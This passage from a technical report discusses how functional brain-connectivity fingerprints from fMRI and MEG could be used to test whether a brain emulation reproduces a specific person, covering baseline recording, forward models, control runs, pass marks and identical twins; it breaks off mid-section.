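The Midnight Scan Club recordings also let researchers separate the sources of variation between profiles. In *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018) used data from nine of the volunteers, each scanned on ten days at rest and during four tasks: judging patterns of dots, judging words, memorizing pictures, and moving parts of the body. They correlated every profile with every other and measured how much more alike two profiles were when they came from the same person, task or set of sessions. The table gives averages of Fisher-transformed correlations, and its last column converts them back to ordinary correlations.

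| What the two profiles share | Similarity | As an ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Task | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Person | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| Person and sessions | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Person and task | 1.34 | 0.87 |

Features common to all the volunteers contributed 0.56, and being the same person added another 0.52. Doing the same task added only 0.04 between different people but 0.26 within one person. A task therefore changes people's profiles noticeably but differently for each person, even when it is as simple as moving a hand. This means researchers can't take the person's resting profile and add a typical task effect from other people. The person has to do the tasks, and the emulation has to do the same ones. Comparing an emulation at rest with a person doing a task would lower the score from about 0.87 to 0.79 even if the emulation were perfect.

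Sharing sessions added only 0.05, but this probably understates how much people vary in ordinary life. Gratton and colleagues pooled five days of data into each "session", which averages out most daily variation, and did all the scanning between midnight and 2 a.m. They suspect that drowsiness accounts for part of the session effect that remained. Mood seems to matter little. In *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect* (2024), a person's mood that day explained less than 3% of the variation in connectivity, if any. Drugs, illness and lost sleep can have larger effects, which a later section covers.

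Watching a film is a useful compromise between resting and doing a task. People move less during films, at least in some age groups, and report falling asleep less often. Shearer and colleagues compared films with rest in 109 people, using about 12 minutes of each on two days, and tried to identify people from the connections of one region at a time. Films worked better in 59 of 379 regions, mostly in visual areas or the temporal lobes, and rest worked better in four. But in the three regions they studied most closely, rest was more reliable when they used less than about five minutes of data.

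The film was different on the second day, which matters for an emulation. A successful emulation will remember every film the person saw in the scanner, and watching a film again is not the same as watching it for the first time. Using a new film in each session, and another for the emulation, avoids this problem. Rest is still worth recording because most of the published evidence comes from it. Elliott and colleagues (2019) propose combining rest and task scans to get a more reliable profile of a person than resting scans alone usually provide.

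### Magnetic and electrical recordings

An fMRI baseline depends on blood flow, and an emulation may not have any. Two other methods measure the electrical activity of neurons more directly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to detect the faint magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Both track activity over thousandths of a second, whereas fMRI tracks it over seconds. Dimitriadis, Routley and colleagues (2023) write in *Multiplexity of human brain oscillations as a personal brain signature* that MEG can detect rhythms from less than one cycle in 100 seconds to 600 cycles per second.

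The drawback is that the sensors are outside the head, so researchers have to calculate where in the brain a signal came from, and they usually use fewer regions. Da Silva Castanheira, Orozco Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation*, divided the cortex into 68 regions, which gives 2,278 connections. They tracked how the strength of the waves in each region rose and fell, and correlated those slower curves instead of the fast waves themselves. They also made a second fingerprint without connections, using the strength of each region's activity at every frequency up to 150 cycles per second.

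| Recordings compared | People | Identified by connectivity | Identified by strength at each frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one five-minute recording | 158 | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Recordings from different days | 47 | 89.4% | 97.9% |
| 30-second pieces from different days | 47 | 83.8% | 61.6% |

Five minutes of MEG thus identified people about as well as a longer fMRI scan, though there were fewer people to tell apart. The method may be recognizing the recording conditions instead of the brain. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues tested this by running empty-room recordings through the same calculations, including each person's own head model, and identified fewer than 20% of people. This concern is greater for results from a single session. *Brainprints* (2022) identified people within one session from half a second of MEG, but notes that patterns this strong may have nothing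 to do with brain activity. A baseline needs MEG from several days for the same reason it needs fMRI from several days.

EEG equipment is cheaper than MEG equipment, and most hospitals have it. Zhang, Li and colleagues recorded people six times over six months and identified more than 90% of them (*On the Specificity and Permanence of Electroencephalography Functional Connectivity*, 2021). But muscle activity contaminates EEG more easily than MEG, and locating the sources of the signal depends more on modelling the head's electrical properties accurately. In 2021, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues considered it still unproven that EEG fingerprints would be as robust as their MEG fingerprints.

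It makes sense to record both fMRI and MEG. fMRI maps the brain in finer spatial detail and covers deep structures as well as the cortex. MEG could reveal timing faults that fMRI might be too slow to show, such as the artificial synchrony Linssen and Koene warn about. EEG is mainly useful for recording between visits.

### How old a baseline can be

People stay identifiable over months and probably years. In *Functional connectivity fingerprints at rest are similar*, software identified people from an earlier fMRI scan with 100% accuracy, even months later. *Heritability of the human connectome* (2018), by the group that developed the connectotype, reports identifying children from scans more than two years apart, despite how much a child's brain changes in that time. In the MEG study, the gaps between recordings ranged from one day to 1,029 days, and people with long gaps were no harder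 to tell apart than people with short ones.

Individual connections do seem to become slightly less reliable with time. In *Graph Theoretical Analysis of Functional Brain Networks* (2011), the average ICC was about 0.28 for scans a short time apart and 0.24 for scans further apart, and the share of connections with at least fair reliability fell from 30% to 23%. The quality of the scans can matter more than the time between them. In the five collections described above, the method identified 75% of a group of young adults after a year but only 65% of another group after a few days.

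St-Onge, Javanray and colleagues (2023), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan*, tested 483 people aged 18 to 89 by matching each person's resting scan to a scan during a simple task. They identified up to 100% of people, depending on which connections they used, and accuracy was steady across ages. A person's two scans were least similar in late middle age, but that pattern largely disappeared when they computed connectivity with ordinary correlations, so it may not matter for a baseline. The steady accuracy means that an 80-year-old can provide a usable baseline, but not that a baseline recorded at 30 would still fit the same person at 80, because the study compared people of different ages rather than following anyone as they aged.

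On this evidence, a baseline up to about three years old should still be good enough to identify its owner. Detecting change is harder because people age and learn, so an old baseline can't separate changes that came before the procedure from errors made during it. The main comparison for detecting change should use sessions from the final year or so before the procedure. Older sessions are still worth keeping because they show how fast the person's connectivity was already changing.

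### A recording plan

No emulation exists to test a recording plan on, so any plan is a judgment based on scans of living people. This one would take about 15 hours of fMRI, plus six shorter visits for MEG. Each member of the Midnight Scan Club gave 11 hours of fMRI.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| 15 fMRI sessions: one a month for a year, and three more within a single week | The monthly sessions capture slow variation, and the close ones show how much of it is noise. An estimate of someone's normal spread is uncertain by about a half with three sessions and a fifth with 15. |
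| In each session, 15 minutes of rest, 15 of a new film, and 10 on each of three tasks, not counting images spoiled by movement | Fifteen minutes is enough for a usable profile from a single session, even in restless people. Over all the sessions, rest and films add up to nearly four hours each. |
| The same three tasks every time, chosen so that an emulation could do them | Tasks change each person's profile in an individual way, so only the person's own task scans will do. |
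| 12 sessions when the person is normally alert and three late in the evening, with a camera on the eyes and a log of sleep, medication and mood | The check needs to allow for ordinary tiredness, and researchers need to know which recordings it affected. |
| MEG on six separate days, with 10 minutes of rest, a film and the same tasks, plus a recording of the empty room | MEG measures fast activity without relying on blood flow, and the empty room shows how much of the match comes from the equipment. |
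| Two further fMRI sessions every year, and one as close to the procedure as possible | They keep the baseline current and measure drift. |

The researchers should record all the fMRI on one scanner with the same settings. *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* (2025) compared two collections of scans made with different settings. The collection a scan belonged to affected its similarity to other scans about as much as everything the women's brains had in common. The researchers should also store the raw recordings as well as the finished profiles, so that they can later clean the person's and the emulation's signals in the same way, using the best methods available at the time. They should withhold some of the sessions from the people who build the emulation.

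Someone who is dying may not have a year. In that case, it would be better to record for 20 minutes on as many days as possible than for hours on one or two, and to put rest and films ahead of tasks, which demand more effort. A late baseline would also include the effects of the illness and its treatment, so any research scans from when the person was healthy would be valuable, even if they were short and came from a different machine.

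## Getting a comparable signal out of an emulation

A *forward model* converts an emulation's simulated firing into the signal a scanner would have recorded. Modelers routinely use forward models on much cruder simulations of living people's brains. Their work shows how to do the conversion, and how it can lower the score of a good simulation or raise the score of a bad one.

### From firing to a simulated scan

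Barkhau, Pellengahr and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Personalized Neuroscience*, simulated the brains of 953 people, using a typical model with 219 regions. A region in this model contains no individual neurons. It has two averages, one for the cells that excite others and one for the cells that inhibit them. With some details left out, the input to region *i*'s excitatory cells is:

Iᵢ = I₀ + wEᵢ − JHᵢ + G Σⱼ CᵢⱼEⱼ

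I₀ is a constant background. Eᵢ and Hᵢ are the region's own excitatory and inhibitory synaptic activity, and *w* and *J* set how strongly they act. The sum adds the input from all the other regions. Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the wiring between regions *i* and *j*, which the researchers estimated with diffusion MRI, a scan that traces bundles of nerve fibers from the movement of water along them. *G* scales all the long-range wiring together.

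The input determines the firing rate:

Rᵢ = (aIᵢ − b) / (1 − e^(−d(aIᵢ − b)))

The constants *a*, *b* and *d* describe how the cells respond to input. Weak input produces almost no firing, and above a threshold the firing rate rises almost linearly.

An emulation wouldn't need either formula, because its neurons fire individually and software can count the spikes. But a region has millions of neurons, and adding up their spikes hides which ones fired. If the wrong half of them fired at the right overall rate, every later step would give the same result.

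Firing then drives synaptic activity:

dEᵢ/dt = −Eᵢ/τ + (1 − Eᵢ)γRᵢ + noise

Synaptic activity, Eᵢ, decays over a time τ. Firing raises it at a rate set by γ, with less effect the closer Eᵢ is to its maximum of 1. Some modelers pass this synaptic activity on to the next step, and others pass on the firing rate. The choice could matter in a region that receives strong input but fires little because of inhibition, since its activity would look high by the first measure and low by the second.

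Like most groups in the field, Barkhau and colleagues then simulate the blood response with the Balloon–Windkessel model, which treats the small veins as a balloon that swells when blood flows in faster than it drains. In the equations below, flow, volume and oxygen-poor hemoglobin all equal 1 at rest, and E is the change in synaptic activity from its resting level.

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
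| Signal that widens the vessels, s | ds/dt = E − κs − λ(f − 1) |
| Blood flow, f | df/dt = s |
| Blood volume, v | T dv/dt = f − v^(1/α) |
| Oxygen-poor hemoglobin, q | T dq/dt = f[1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f)]/ρ − v^(1/α) × q/v |
| Scanner signal, y | y = V₀[k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)] |

The constants κ and λ control how quickly the flow settles back. *T* is the time blood takes to pass through, α is the stiffness of the veins, and ρ is the share of oxygen that the tissue extracts at rest. V₀ is the share of the tissue that is blood, and the three *k* values depend on the scanner. When neurons become active, fresh blood arrives faster than they can use its oxygen. This flushes out oxygen-poor hemoglobin, and the scanner's signal rises because that hemoglobin weakens it. The signal peaks about five seconds after the activity.

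Modelers usually give every region and every person the same blood-response constants, although real blood vessels vary. Suppose two regions are active exactly in step, but the blood response in one lags by two seconds. The measured correlation is still 0.99 for fluctuations that take 100 seconds to repeat, but it falls to 0.81 for those that take 20 seconds and 0.31 for those that take 10. All three are within the range that Barkhau and colleagues kept after filtering. An emulation that reproduced the neural activity perfectly but used standard blood-response constants would get such a connection wrong, because the correlation measured in the person depends partly on their blood vessels.

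Researchers could measure the person's own blood response, for instance during breath-holding, and build it into the forward model. That would be fairer to a good emulation, but it would also help a poor one, because the signal would then include individual features that didn't come from the emulated neurons.

Some modelers don't simulate the blood-flow response. *Exploring dynamical whole-brain models in high-dimensional parameter spaces* (Wischnewski, Jarre and colleagues, 2025) represents each region as an oscillator that completes one cycle every 10 to 100 seconds, and treats its output directly as the scanner signal. This is reasonable for studying how wiring shapes functional connectivity, but it wouldn't work for an emulation, whose neurons operate on a scale of milliseconds.

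### Scanner noise and averaging

The simulated signal now needs the same treatment as the baseline. Wischnewski and colleagues sampled their simulation every 0.72 seconds to match the interval between images in the scans they used. They also discarded the first 500 seconds, because a simulation takes time to settle from an arbitrary starting point. An emulation may need a settling period too, and its time has to be measured in simulated seconds, since the computer could run it faster or slower than a living brain.

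A real scan contains noise, which weakens correlations. If a share sᵢ of region *i*'s variation is signal and the rest is noise, then:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(sᵢsⱼ)

Two pairs of regions might each have a true correlation of 0.6. If both regions in the first pair are 90% signal, their measured correlation is 0.54. If one region in the second pair lies near the sinuses and is only 50% signal, while the other is 90%, their measured correlation is 0.40. An emulation with no added noise would show 0.6 for both pairs and lack a difference that is present in the baseline.

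Leaving out the noise can also inflate an emulation's score. By the MyConnectome estimate, a nine-minute recording correlates at 0.82 with the person's long-run profile but at only 0.67 with another nine-minute recording. A flawless emulation that ran noise-free for many hours would approach the long-run profile, so it would score about 0.82 against a nine-minute baseline, higher than the person's own second scan. An emulation with real faults could score well below 0.82 and still do as well as that second scan. To compare an emulation with repeat scans, researchers should run it for the same length of time and add realistic noise. They should base the noise on general measurements of the scanner, because noise taken from the person's own recordings would again introduce individual information.

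The model that Barkhau and colleagues used starts with regions, but an emulation could supply a signal for every voxel of the original scan. Because the blood equations aren't linear, it is better to apply them to each voxel and average afterwards than to average the neurons first. The software can then use the same atlas, cleaning steps and correlation formula as for the person.

### Rest without a body

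Breathing and heartbeat affect a scan in two ways. They move blood around, which changes the measured signal even if no neuron responds, and they send signals to the brain that change neural activity.

The first effect adds a shared fluctuation to many regions, and this fluctuation makes up a larger share of the signal near big blood vessels. A uniform share would do little harm, since correlating two profiles ignores a uniform shift, but an uneven share distorts the profile. Suppose two pairs of regions both have a neural correlation of 0.3. Where the bodily fluctuation makes up 40% of the signal, the measured correlation is 0.58, and where it makes up 5%, it is 0.34. Some of this unevenness is individual because people's vessels differ, and an emulation without a circulation would lack it. Researchers can record breathing and pulse during the baseline scans and remove the parts of the signal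 that follow them, but this works imperfectly and can remove some neural activity as well.

Cleaning can't correct the second effect. A person at rest in a scanner lies on a hard table, hears loud knocking, feels the air on their face, and may be hungry or need the toilet. An emulation with no inputs gets none of this, so it would be closer to a person in extreme sensory deprivation than to a person resting. Zanichelli and colleagues include the encoding of light, sound and body-wide signals such as hormones among the steps of brain emulation, but report that models still mostly omit neuromodulators and aren't yet routinely linked to a simulated body. Neuromodulators also help control whether a brain is awake. Without them, it isn't clear that the emulation can be at rest in the ordinary sense, rather than asleep or in a state no living person enters.

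To run a resting scan on an emulation, researchers would therefore have to specify what it sees, the scanner noise it hears, the feel of the table, and plausible signals from the lungs, heart and gut. They would need to record these details during the person's own sessions, when doing so is easy, because they couldn't do it later. Films are easier to reproduce because the pictures and sound come from a file. But a person's eyes move while watching, and their body tenses at the frightening parts, so researchers would still need to simulate eye movements and bodily reactions.

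An emulation has one practical advantage over a living person, because its builders can save its state before a session and repeat the session from that state. They can change one thing at a time, such as the breathing or the background noise, or remove body signals entirely. Any change in the profile beyond the normal scatter between runs would come from that alteration. This would show how much of a poor score the missing body could explain.

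### How closely existing models match their subjects

Most existing human models have no more than a few hundred regions and describe each with a handful of equations. They still produce connectivity profiles, and researchers have compared many of these with the profiles of the people whose scans they used.

Barkhau and colleagues provide the most useful test. They fitted three versions of their model to each of 1,444 resting scans, which included second scans of 491 people taken two years after the first. The smallest version has four adjustable values for the whole brain. The middle one has 658, because each region gets three of its own. The largest has four general values plus the strength of the wiring between every pair of regions, 23,875 in total. For each scan, they checked how much of the variation across connections the model explained, and whether its simulated profile resembled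 that scan more than any other scan.

| Compared with a person's measured profile | Variation explained | Correct scan picked from 1,444 |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the person's wiring, with no simulation | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| Model with 4 adjustable values | 4.1% | 0.14% |
| Model with 658 adjustable values | 19.2% | 25.9% |
| Model with 23,875 adjustable values | 56.6% | 99.8% |
| Average profile of all the participants | 37.2% | Cannot pick anyone |
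| The same person's scan two years later | 31.3% | Not reported |

The average profile is the same for everyone, so it can't distinguish one person from another. It still fits individuals about twice as well as the 658-value model, which picks the right scan a quarter of the time, about 370 times as often as chance. Reporting only how well a model fits its subject therefore doesn't show whether it resembles that subject in particular.

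The average also fits people better than their own later scans do, as the calculation in the section on matching profiles predicts. The effect is larger here because the scans lasted only eight minutes.

The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the largest version has more adjustable values than the 23,871 connections in a 219-region profile, and its creators tested it on the same scans they had fitted it to. A more relevant test for an emulation would be to fit the model to a person's first scan and see whether its output can be used to pick out their second scan from other people's.

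Other human models fit about as well, but researchers seldom compare them with other people. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.45 between the simulated and measured profiles of 30 patients. The simulations did better than the patients' wiring maps alone, but that is a much easier standard to beat than other patients' models. Wischnewski and colleagues fitted up to 103 values for each of 272 people, which gave a considerably better fit than two or three values. When they repeated the fitting, the simulated profiles stayed stable, but the fitted values varied.

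Two further studies did compare people, but they compared the fitted models with each other. *Identification of modulated whole-brain dynamical models from nonstationary electrophysiological data* (2025) split each person's EEG recordings in half and fitted a model to each half. The two models' internal connection strengths correlated at 0.77 within a person and 0.62 between people. *Test-retest reliability of regression dynamic causal modeling* (2022) reports that models fitted to two separate fMRI sessions could often identify people almost perfectly. In both studies, every model was fitted to a recording of the person's activity, so the models are in effect elaborate summaries of those recordings. An emulation built from preserved tissue would have to produce the person's profile without such a recording.

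### Virtual mice and the Digital Brain

A study of mice comes closer to that situation. Melozzi, Bergmann and colleagues (2019), in *Individual structural features constrain the mouse functional connectome*, scanned 19 awake mice about six times each and modeled each one in The Virtual Brain, an open platform for simulating whole brains from their wiring. The models used the same equations and the same settings in every region and differed only in their wiring, so any individual pattern in the simulated profiles had to come from the wiring.

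The simulated profile's average correlation with a mouse's measured profiles was 0.415 when the model used that mouse's own wiring and 0.377 when it used the average wiring of all 19 mice. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it is the best evidence so far that a forward model can reproduce individual differences in functional connectivity from individual wiring. However, the researchers compared each mouse with the average, not with each of the other 18 mice, so the study doesn't show how often the method would identify the right animal.

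A better fit doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more faithful to the individual, because a good generic wiring map can outscore a poor individual one. Melozzi and colleagues also used a map from the Allen Institute, which had traced connections in hundreds of other mice by injecting a substance that travels along nerve fibers. This composite scored 0.488, higher than each animal's own diffusion MRI map, although it contained nothing about that animal. Tracers show which way a connection runs and pick up long fibers that diffusion MRI misses. When the researchers removed the information about direction, the score fell to 0.418.

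A synapse-level map records the direction of connections, long fibers and the individual's own wiring pattern, which gives some reason to expect an emulation to score higher than any current model. Melozzi and colleagues used the correlation between an animal's repeat scans as the upper limit for their models. They acknowledge that differences in the blood response could affect how wiring relates to measured connectivity.

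The largest human model is Fudan University's Digital Brain, also known as the Digital Twin Brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du et al., 2024) describes a version with up to 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, constrained by one person's MRI scans. The software connects individual neurons at random within limits set by the scans.

In related experiments with a model of 20 billion neurons, the same team found a correlation of 0.55 between the model's resting connectivity and that of the volunteer who supplied the scans. The match improved as they added neurons. But they had fitted the input to the model's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, so that its signal followed the volunteer's scan almost exactly. Part of the match therefore came from the scan itself. In a smaller version with a billion neurons, the correlation was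 0.38 when only the thalamus received fitted input, and 0.55 when four more areas that handle signals from the body also received it. The team takes this as support for the idea that resting activity reflects the state of the body. That may well be true, but fitting the input to more areas also puts more of the volunteer's scan into the model.

All of this work used a single volunteer. The correlation of 0.55 is lower than what Barkhau and colleagues got from an average profile, which explained 37% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.61. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different atlases and scans. Still, a comparison with one person can't show whether the Digital Brain resembles that person or people in general. The team could find out fairly easily by also comparing the model's output with scans of a few hundred strangers.

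### Matches that come from anatomy alone

Even a model that clearly resembles its own subject might do so for the wrong reason. In *Spurious correlations in surface-based functional brain imaging*, Jeganathan, Koussis and colleagues (2025) identified people from recordings that contained no brain activity.

Many laboratories map fMRI data onto a mesh of points that follows the folded surface of each person's cortex. The points are about 1 mm apart in the grooves and up to 3 mm apart on the ridges. Software usually smooths the data by blending each point with its neighbors. Points in a groove have closer neighbors, so smoothing makes their signals more alike than those of points on a ridge. The correlations between nearby points therefore reflect the person's pattern of folds, which is highly distinctive.

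Jeganathan and colleagues assigned independent random noise to every point on the cortical surfaces of 20 people from the Human Connectome Project, then smoothed it lightly. They repeated the process with fresh noise to create a second simulated scan of each person, and ran the usual fingerprint matching.

The method identified the right person 98% of the time on average when it used single points and matched within one region at a time. Accuracy was 75% in the worst of the 300 regions, and chance was 5%. Averaging the points in each region and then correlating the regions, as most fingerprinting studies do, reduced accuracy to exactly 5%.

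The artifact also depends on points that are close together. When the researchers excluded pairs within about 5 mm of each other, identification from noise dropped to chance even at the fine scale, while real resting scans remained easy to identify. A newer mesh with more even spacing didn't solve the problem. People could still be identified from noise 48% of the time, compared with 42% for an older mesh of similar resolution, apparently because the remaining unevenness was more specific to each person.

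This is good news for the fingerprints described so far, which mostly compare whole regions. It matters more for the local ones. Regional homogeneity did best in some of the tests by Larabi and colleagues, but Jeganathan and colleagues warn that it will be too high in the grooves if calculated on a surface mesh. They found no significant link between local correlation and folding in data left as voxels.

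The cortex's grooves contribute too much to a region's average because they hold more points per square millimeter. Weighting each point by the area it covers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Whoever checks an emulation should use the same weights for the person and the emulation, or the two profiles will describe slightly different parts of the brain.

These experiments don't cover one way an emulation could pass on anatomy alone. The noise at one point was unrelated to the noise at distant points, whereas an emulation contains the person's actual wiring, which links distant regions. Wiring is highly individual. In *Cohort-amortized personalization*, Esmaeili, Woodman and colleagues (2026) compressed the diffusion MRI wiring maps of 461 people to 16 numbers each. These numbers distinguished people more than 99% of the time within an atlas, and 98% of the time on average between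 different atlases. Each person's maps came from the same scan, which makes this easier than recognizing someone from a new scan.

So far, little of that individuality seems to appear in the simulated activity. In the study by Barkhau and colleagues, wiring was almost the only thing specific to each person in the four-value model, which picked the right scan only twice in 1,444 attempts. But diffusion MRI measures wiring crudely, as the mouse tracers showed, and eight-minute scans are noisy targets. A synapse-level map might preserve much more of a person's pattern. The wiring might then produce a recognizable profile even if the builders got the cells' responses and the chemistry wrong.

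Domhof, Eickhoff and Popovych (2022) found in *Reliability and subject specificity of personalized whole-brain dynamical models* that simulated results can be more reliable, and more specific to the individual, than the real scans. Using a person's own data helped, though the choice of atlas had a much larger effect. The simulations probably had this advantage because they repeat whatever is fixed in their inputs without the noise of a new recording. Two runs of the same emulation would agree closely for the same reason, whether or not they resembled the person.

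### Control runs

Running the same comparison on inputs that lack the emulated activity shows how much of a match comes from that activity. Jeganathan and colleagues recommend passing smoothed noise through the full analysis in place of real data. An emulation needs several controls of this kind, all run with the same forward model, atlas, cleaning steps and recording length as the emulation itself.

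| Control run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random noise on the person's own anatomy, with no wiring | Identity that leaks in through the shape of the brain, the blood model or the processing. At the level of regions it should be at chance. |
| Another person's dynamics on the person's own anatomy | How much of the match the wiring produces by itself |
| The average profile of many people | How much of the match any human brain would get |
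| The emulation with standard blood vessels, and again with the person's own | How much of the match comes from the vessels |
| The person's own repeat scans | The ceiling for an emulation with equally noisy recordings |

The second control is the most informative and the hardest to build. "Dynamics" here means everything that determines how a given wiring diagram behaves, such as how readily cells fire, how strongly synapses act and how much of each neuromodulator is present. Two brains don't have matching neurons, so builders would have to transfer these settings by region and cell type rather than cell by cell. Several donors would be better than one, since a single donor might happen to resemble the person.

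Suppose an emulation scores 0.60 against the baseline, repeat scans of the person score 0.67, and versions with the person's anatomy but other people's dynamics score 0.50. The anatomy is then enough to produce most of the 0.60, and the emulation has covered only about three fifths of the remaining distance to the 0.67 ceiling. Without this control, the emulation would look nearly perfect. If the swapped versions also scored 0.60, the match would provide no evidence that the person's own dynamics had survived. These scores are invented, except for the ceiling, which comes from the MyConnectome estimate.

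Researchers could try a version of the swap today. The 658-value model keeps a person's wiring separate from the three values for each region, so they could easily combine one volunteer's wiring with another's regional values and see whose scans the result resembles. They would have to fit the values using different scans from the ones used for the comparison.

Researchers can also practice on artificial brains. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* generates virtual brain tissue whose structure and function its makers know completely, so researchers can test reconstruction methods against a known answer. Nobody understands a real brain well enough to use it this way. The same approach could test a forward model. Researchers could copy a virtual brain, alter the copy's dynamics but not its wiring, and simulate a scan of both. If the two profiles came out the same, the measurement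 would have missed the change, and researchers would know this before anyone relied on the check.

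## Setting the pass mark

Suppose the control runs have gone well and an emulation's profile correlates at 0.70 with the person's baseline. Whether that is good enough depends on what the researchers want to know, because "fingerprinting" can refer to three different questions.

Identification means finding whose profile this is by picking the closest match in a group. *Verification* means checking whether a profile belongs to one named person. The software compares it with that person's stored profile and accepts it if the score reaches a pass mark. *Change detection* means checking whether a profile lies outside the range that the same person normally produces. Most of the success rates in earlier sections are for identification, which is the least useful of the three for checking an emulation, because the builders already know whose brain they copied and want to know whether the copying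 changed anything.

### False acceptance and false rejection

*Connectome brain fingerprinting* (Fraschini, Demuru and colleagues, 2025) argues that neuroscientists should adopt the standard error measures that engineers use for fingerprint readers and face scanners. In verification, genuine scores come from comparing two recordings of the same person, and impostor scores come from comparing recordings of different people. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of impostor scores that reach the pass mark, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of genuine scores that fall short of it. Raising the pass mark reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The *equal error rate* is the value of both rates at the pass mark where they are equal. It is zero only when the two sets of scores don't overlap.

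The identifiability score, which is based on the gap between the average genuine score and the average impostor score, is a poor guide to these errors because it ignores how widely the scores vary. For example, a group with an average genuine score of 0.60 and an average impostor score of 0.45 has an identifiability score of 15 whatever the spread. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.03, a pass mark halfway between the averages misclassifies 0.6% of comparisons. If the standard deviation is 0.10, it misclassifies 23%.

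Fraschini and colleagues simulated 256 such scenarios with different averages and spreads, and computed the equal error rate, the identifiability score and a related measure called D_self for each. D_self is a person's correlation with themselves minus their average correlation with other people, divided by the standard deviation of their correlations with other people. The equal error rate correlated at −0.71 with the identifiability score and at −0.54 with D_self. Fraschini and colleagues call these correlations high, but even among scenarios with an equal error rate of zero, both measures ranged from low to high. D_self accounts for the spread in correlations with other people but not for the spread in genuine scores, which determines how often the check rejects the right person.

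The two correlations come from simulations rather than real scans, and they depend on which scenarios were simulated. The argument doesn't need real scans, though. Neither measure corresponds to a fixed error rate, so neither can set a pass mark.

### Larger groups

Identification gets harder as the group grows, because every extra person is another chance of a wrong match. Li, Wisner and Atluri (2021), in *Feature selection framework for functional connectome fingerprinting*, measured this in 1,003 people from the Human Connectome Project, using about 30 minutes of resting-state scanning on each of two days. Accuracy fell from 94% in groups of 100 to 90% in groups of 1,000. The share of people who had a profile closer to someone else's than to their own from the other day also rose, from 7% to 12%.

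If every stranger had the same small chance of outscoring the right person, accuracy would have fallen much further, from 94% in groups of 100 to 54% in groups of 1,000. Most of the errors probably involve a minority of people, perhaps those with noisy scans, while almost no stranger comes close to matching the rest.

Only projections are available for larger groups. Waller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the replicability, specificity, and generalizability of connectome fingerprints*, used data from about 900 people and expected accuracy to drop considerably. Li and colleagues report those estimates as 62% for 10,000 people and 42% for 100,000. Their own projections for 100,000 people are 81% to 83% with the full profile and 97% with about 259 selected connections. The estimates for 100,000 people come from different data and methods, and all extrapolate about a hundredfold, so none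 deserves much confidence.

Verifying one named person avoids this problem, because the software compares the new profile with only one stored profile. If a pass mark lets through one stranger in 1,000, adding people to the database doesn't change that rate. A large city contains more strangers who would pass, but this matters only if many of them try, and an emulation is a single candidate.

In verification, a method that identifies people well can still be bad at rejecting the wrong ones. Horien and colleagues point out that specificity fell in the study by Waller and colleagues once a match also had to reach a minimum correlation. They doubt that this matters much for research that aims to predict behavior or the course of an illness, but it matters a great deal for checking an emulation, where the purpose is to reject a bad copy. The classifier trained by Larabi and colleagues was also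 bad at rejecting wrong matches when it used connectivity profiles, although those profiles had identified everyone at rest.

### Matching a profile and naming its owner

Recognizing two profiles as the same person's is also different from finding out who that person is. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) rated 34 kinds of brain data from 1 to 5. They gave fMRI connectivity tables 4 for how well they single out an individual, but only 2 for how likely anyone is to link them to a real identity. They call such data "distinctive" and class only raw structural scans, which can show the face, as identifiable.

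To name the owner of an anonymous profile, someone would need another profile of the same person with a name attached, and few collections of named profiles are public. Identification also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Pernet and colleagues cite a study of structural scans with the faces removed, in which software found the right person 9.6% of the time among 157 candidates, 0.8% among 6,500 and 0.03% among 865,000. The last figure is still about 260 times better than guessing, so the scans contain information about the individual even when they are too unreliable to name that person in practice.

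The baseline used to check an emulation is linked to the person's name, which creates a privacy risk. Anyone who obtains it could use it to look for that person's scans in supposedly anonymous research collections.

### Identical twins

In published studies, the impostors are almost always strangers, who differ from the person in genes, upbringing and anatomy. A faulty emulation would probably have most of the person's wiring, so its scores would be much closer to the person's own than a stranger's are. A false acceptance rate measured on strangers is therefore a poor estimate of how often such an emulation would pass. Researchers would need profiles from many slightly altered copies of known people to measure that, and no such dataset exists.

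Identical twins are the nearest substitute because they share almost all their genes and usually grew up in the same home. *Cognitive-Behavioral Predictors of Individual Variability of Functional Connectivity in Healthy Young Adults* reports that profiles were more alike within 119 pairs of identical twins than within 67 pairs of fraternal twins or 138 pairs of ordinary siblings, and least alike within random pairs.

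Identical twins' profiles are so similar that ordinary fingerprinting would often name a person's twin if the database contained the twin's profile but not the person's own. In *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, researchers searched 380 profiles for the closest match to each of 246 identical twins, leaving out the person's own profile. The closest match was the other twin 57% of the time, compared with well under 1% by chance.

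Better identification may not help with this. Abbas, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Tangent functional connectomes uncover more unique phenotypic traits*, ran the same matching procedure on repeat scans of the same person, on identical twins and on fraternal twins. They first transformed each table of correlations relative to an average table, because the correlations in a table constrain one another. With atlases of more than 300 cortical regions, and one setting tuned for identification, this method identified all 426 unrelated people at rest and in each of seven tasks. But the transformation also improved the matching of twins to each other, so the method had become more sensitive to patterns that relatives share as well as to those that distinguish one person from everyone else. Perfect identification among strangers is therefore no evidence that a method can tell a person from a near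 copy.

A more direct question is how much identical twins differ once we allow for noise. Raghav, Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome*, estimated this for each connection, using 116 pairs of identical twins and 63 pairs of fraternal twins. They calculated how strongly the connection's values correlate across repeat scans of the same people (r_repeat) and across pairs of identical twins (r_twin). They then split up the variation:

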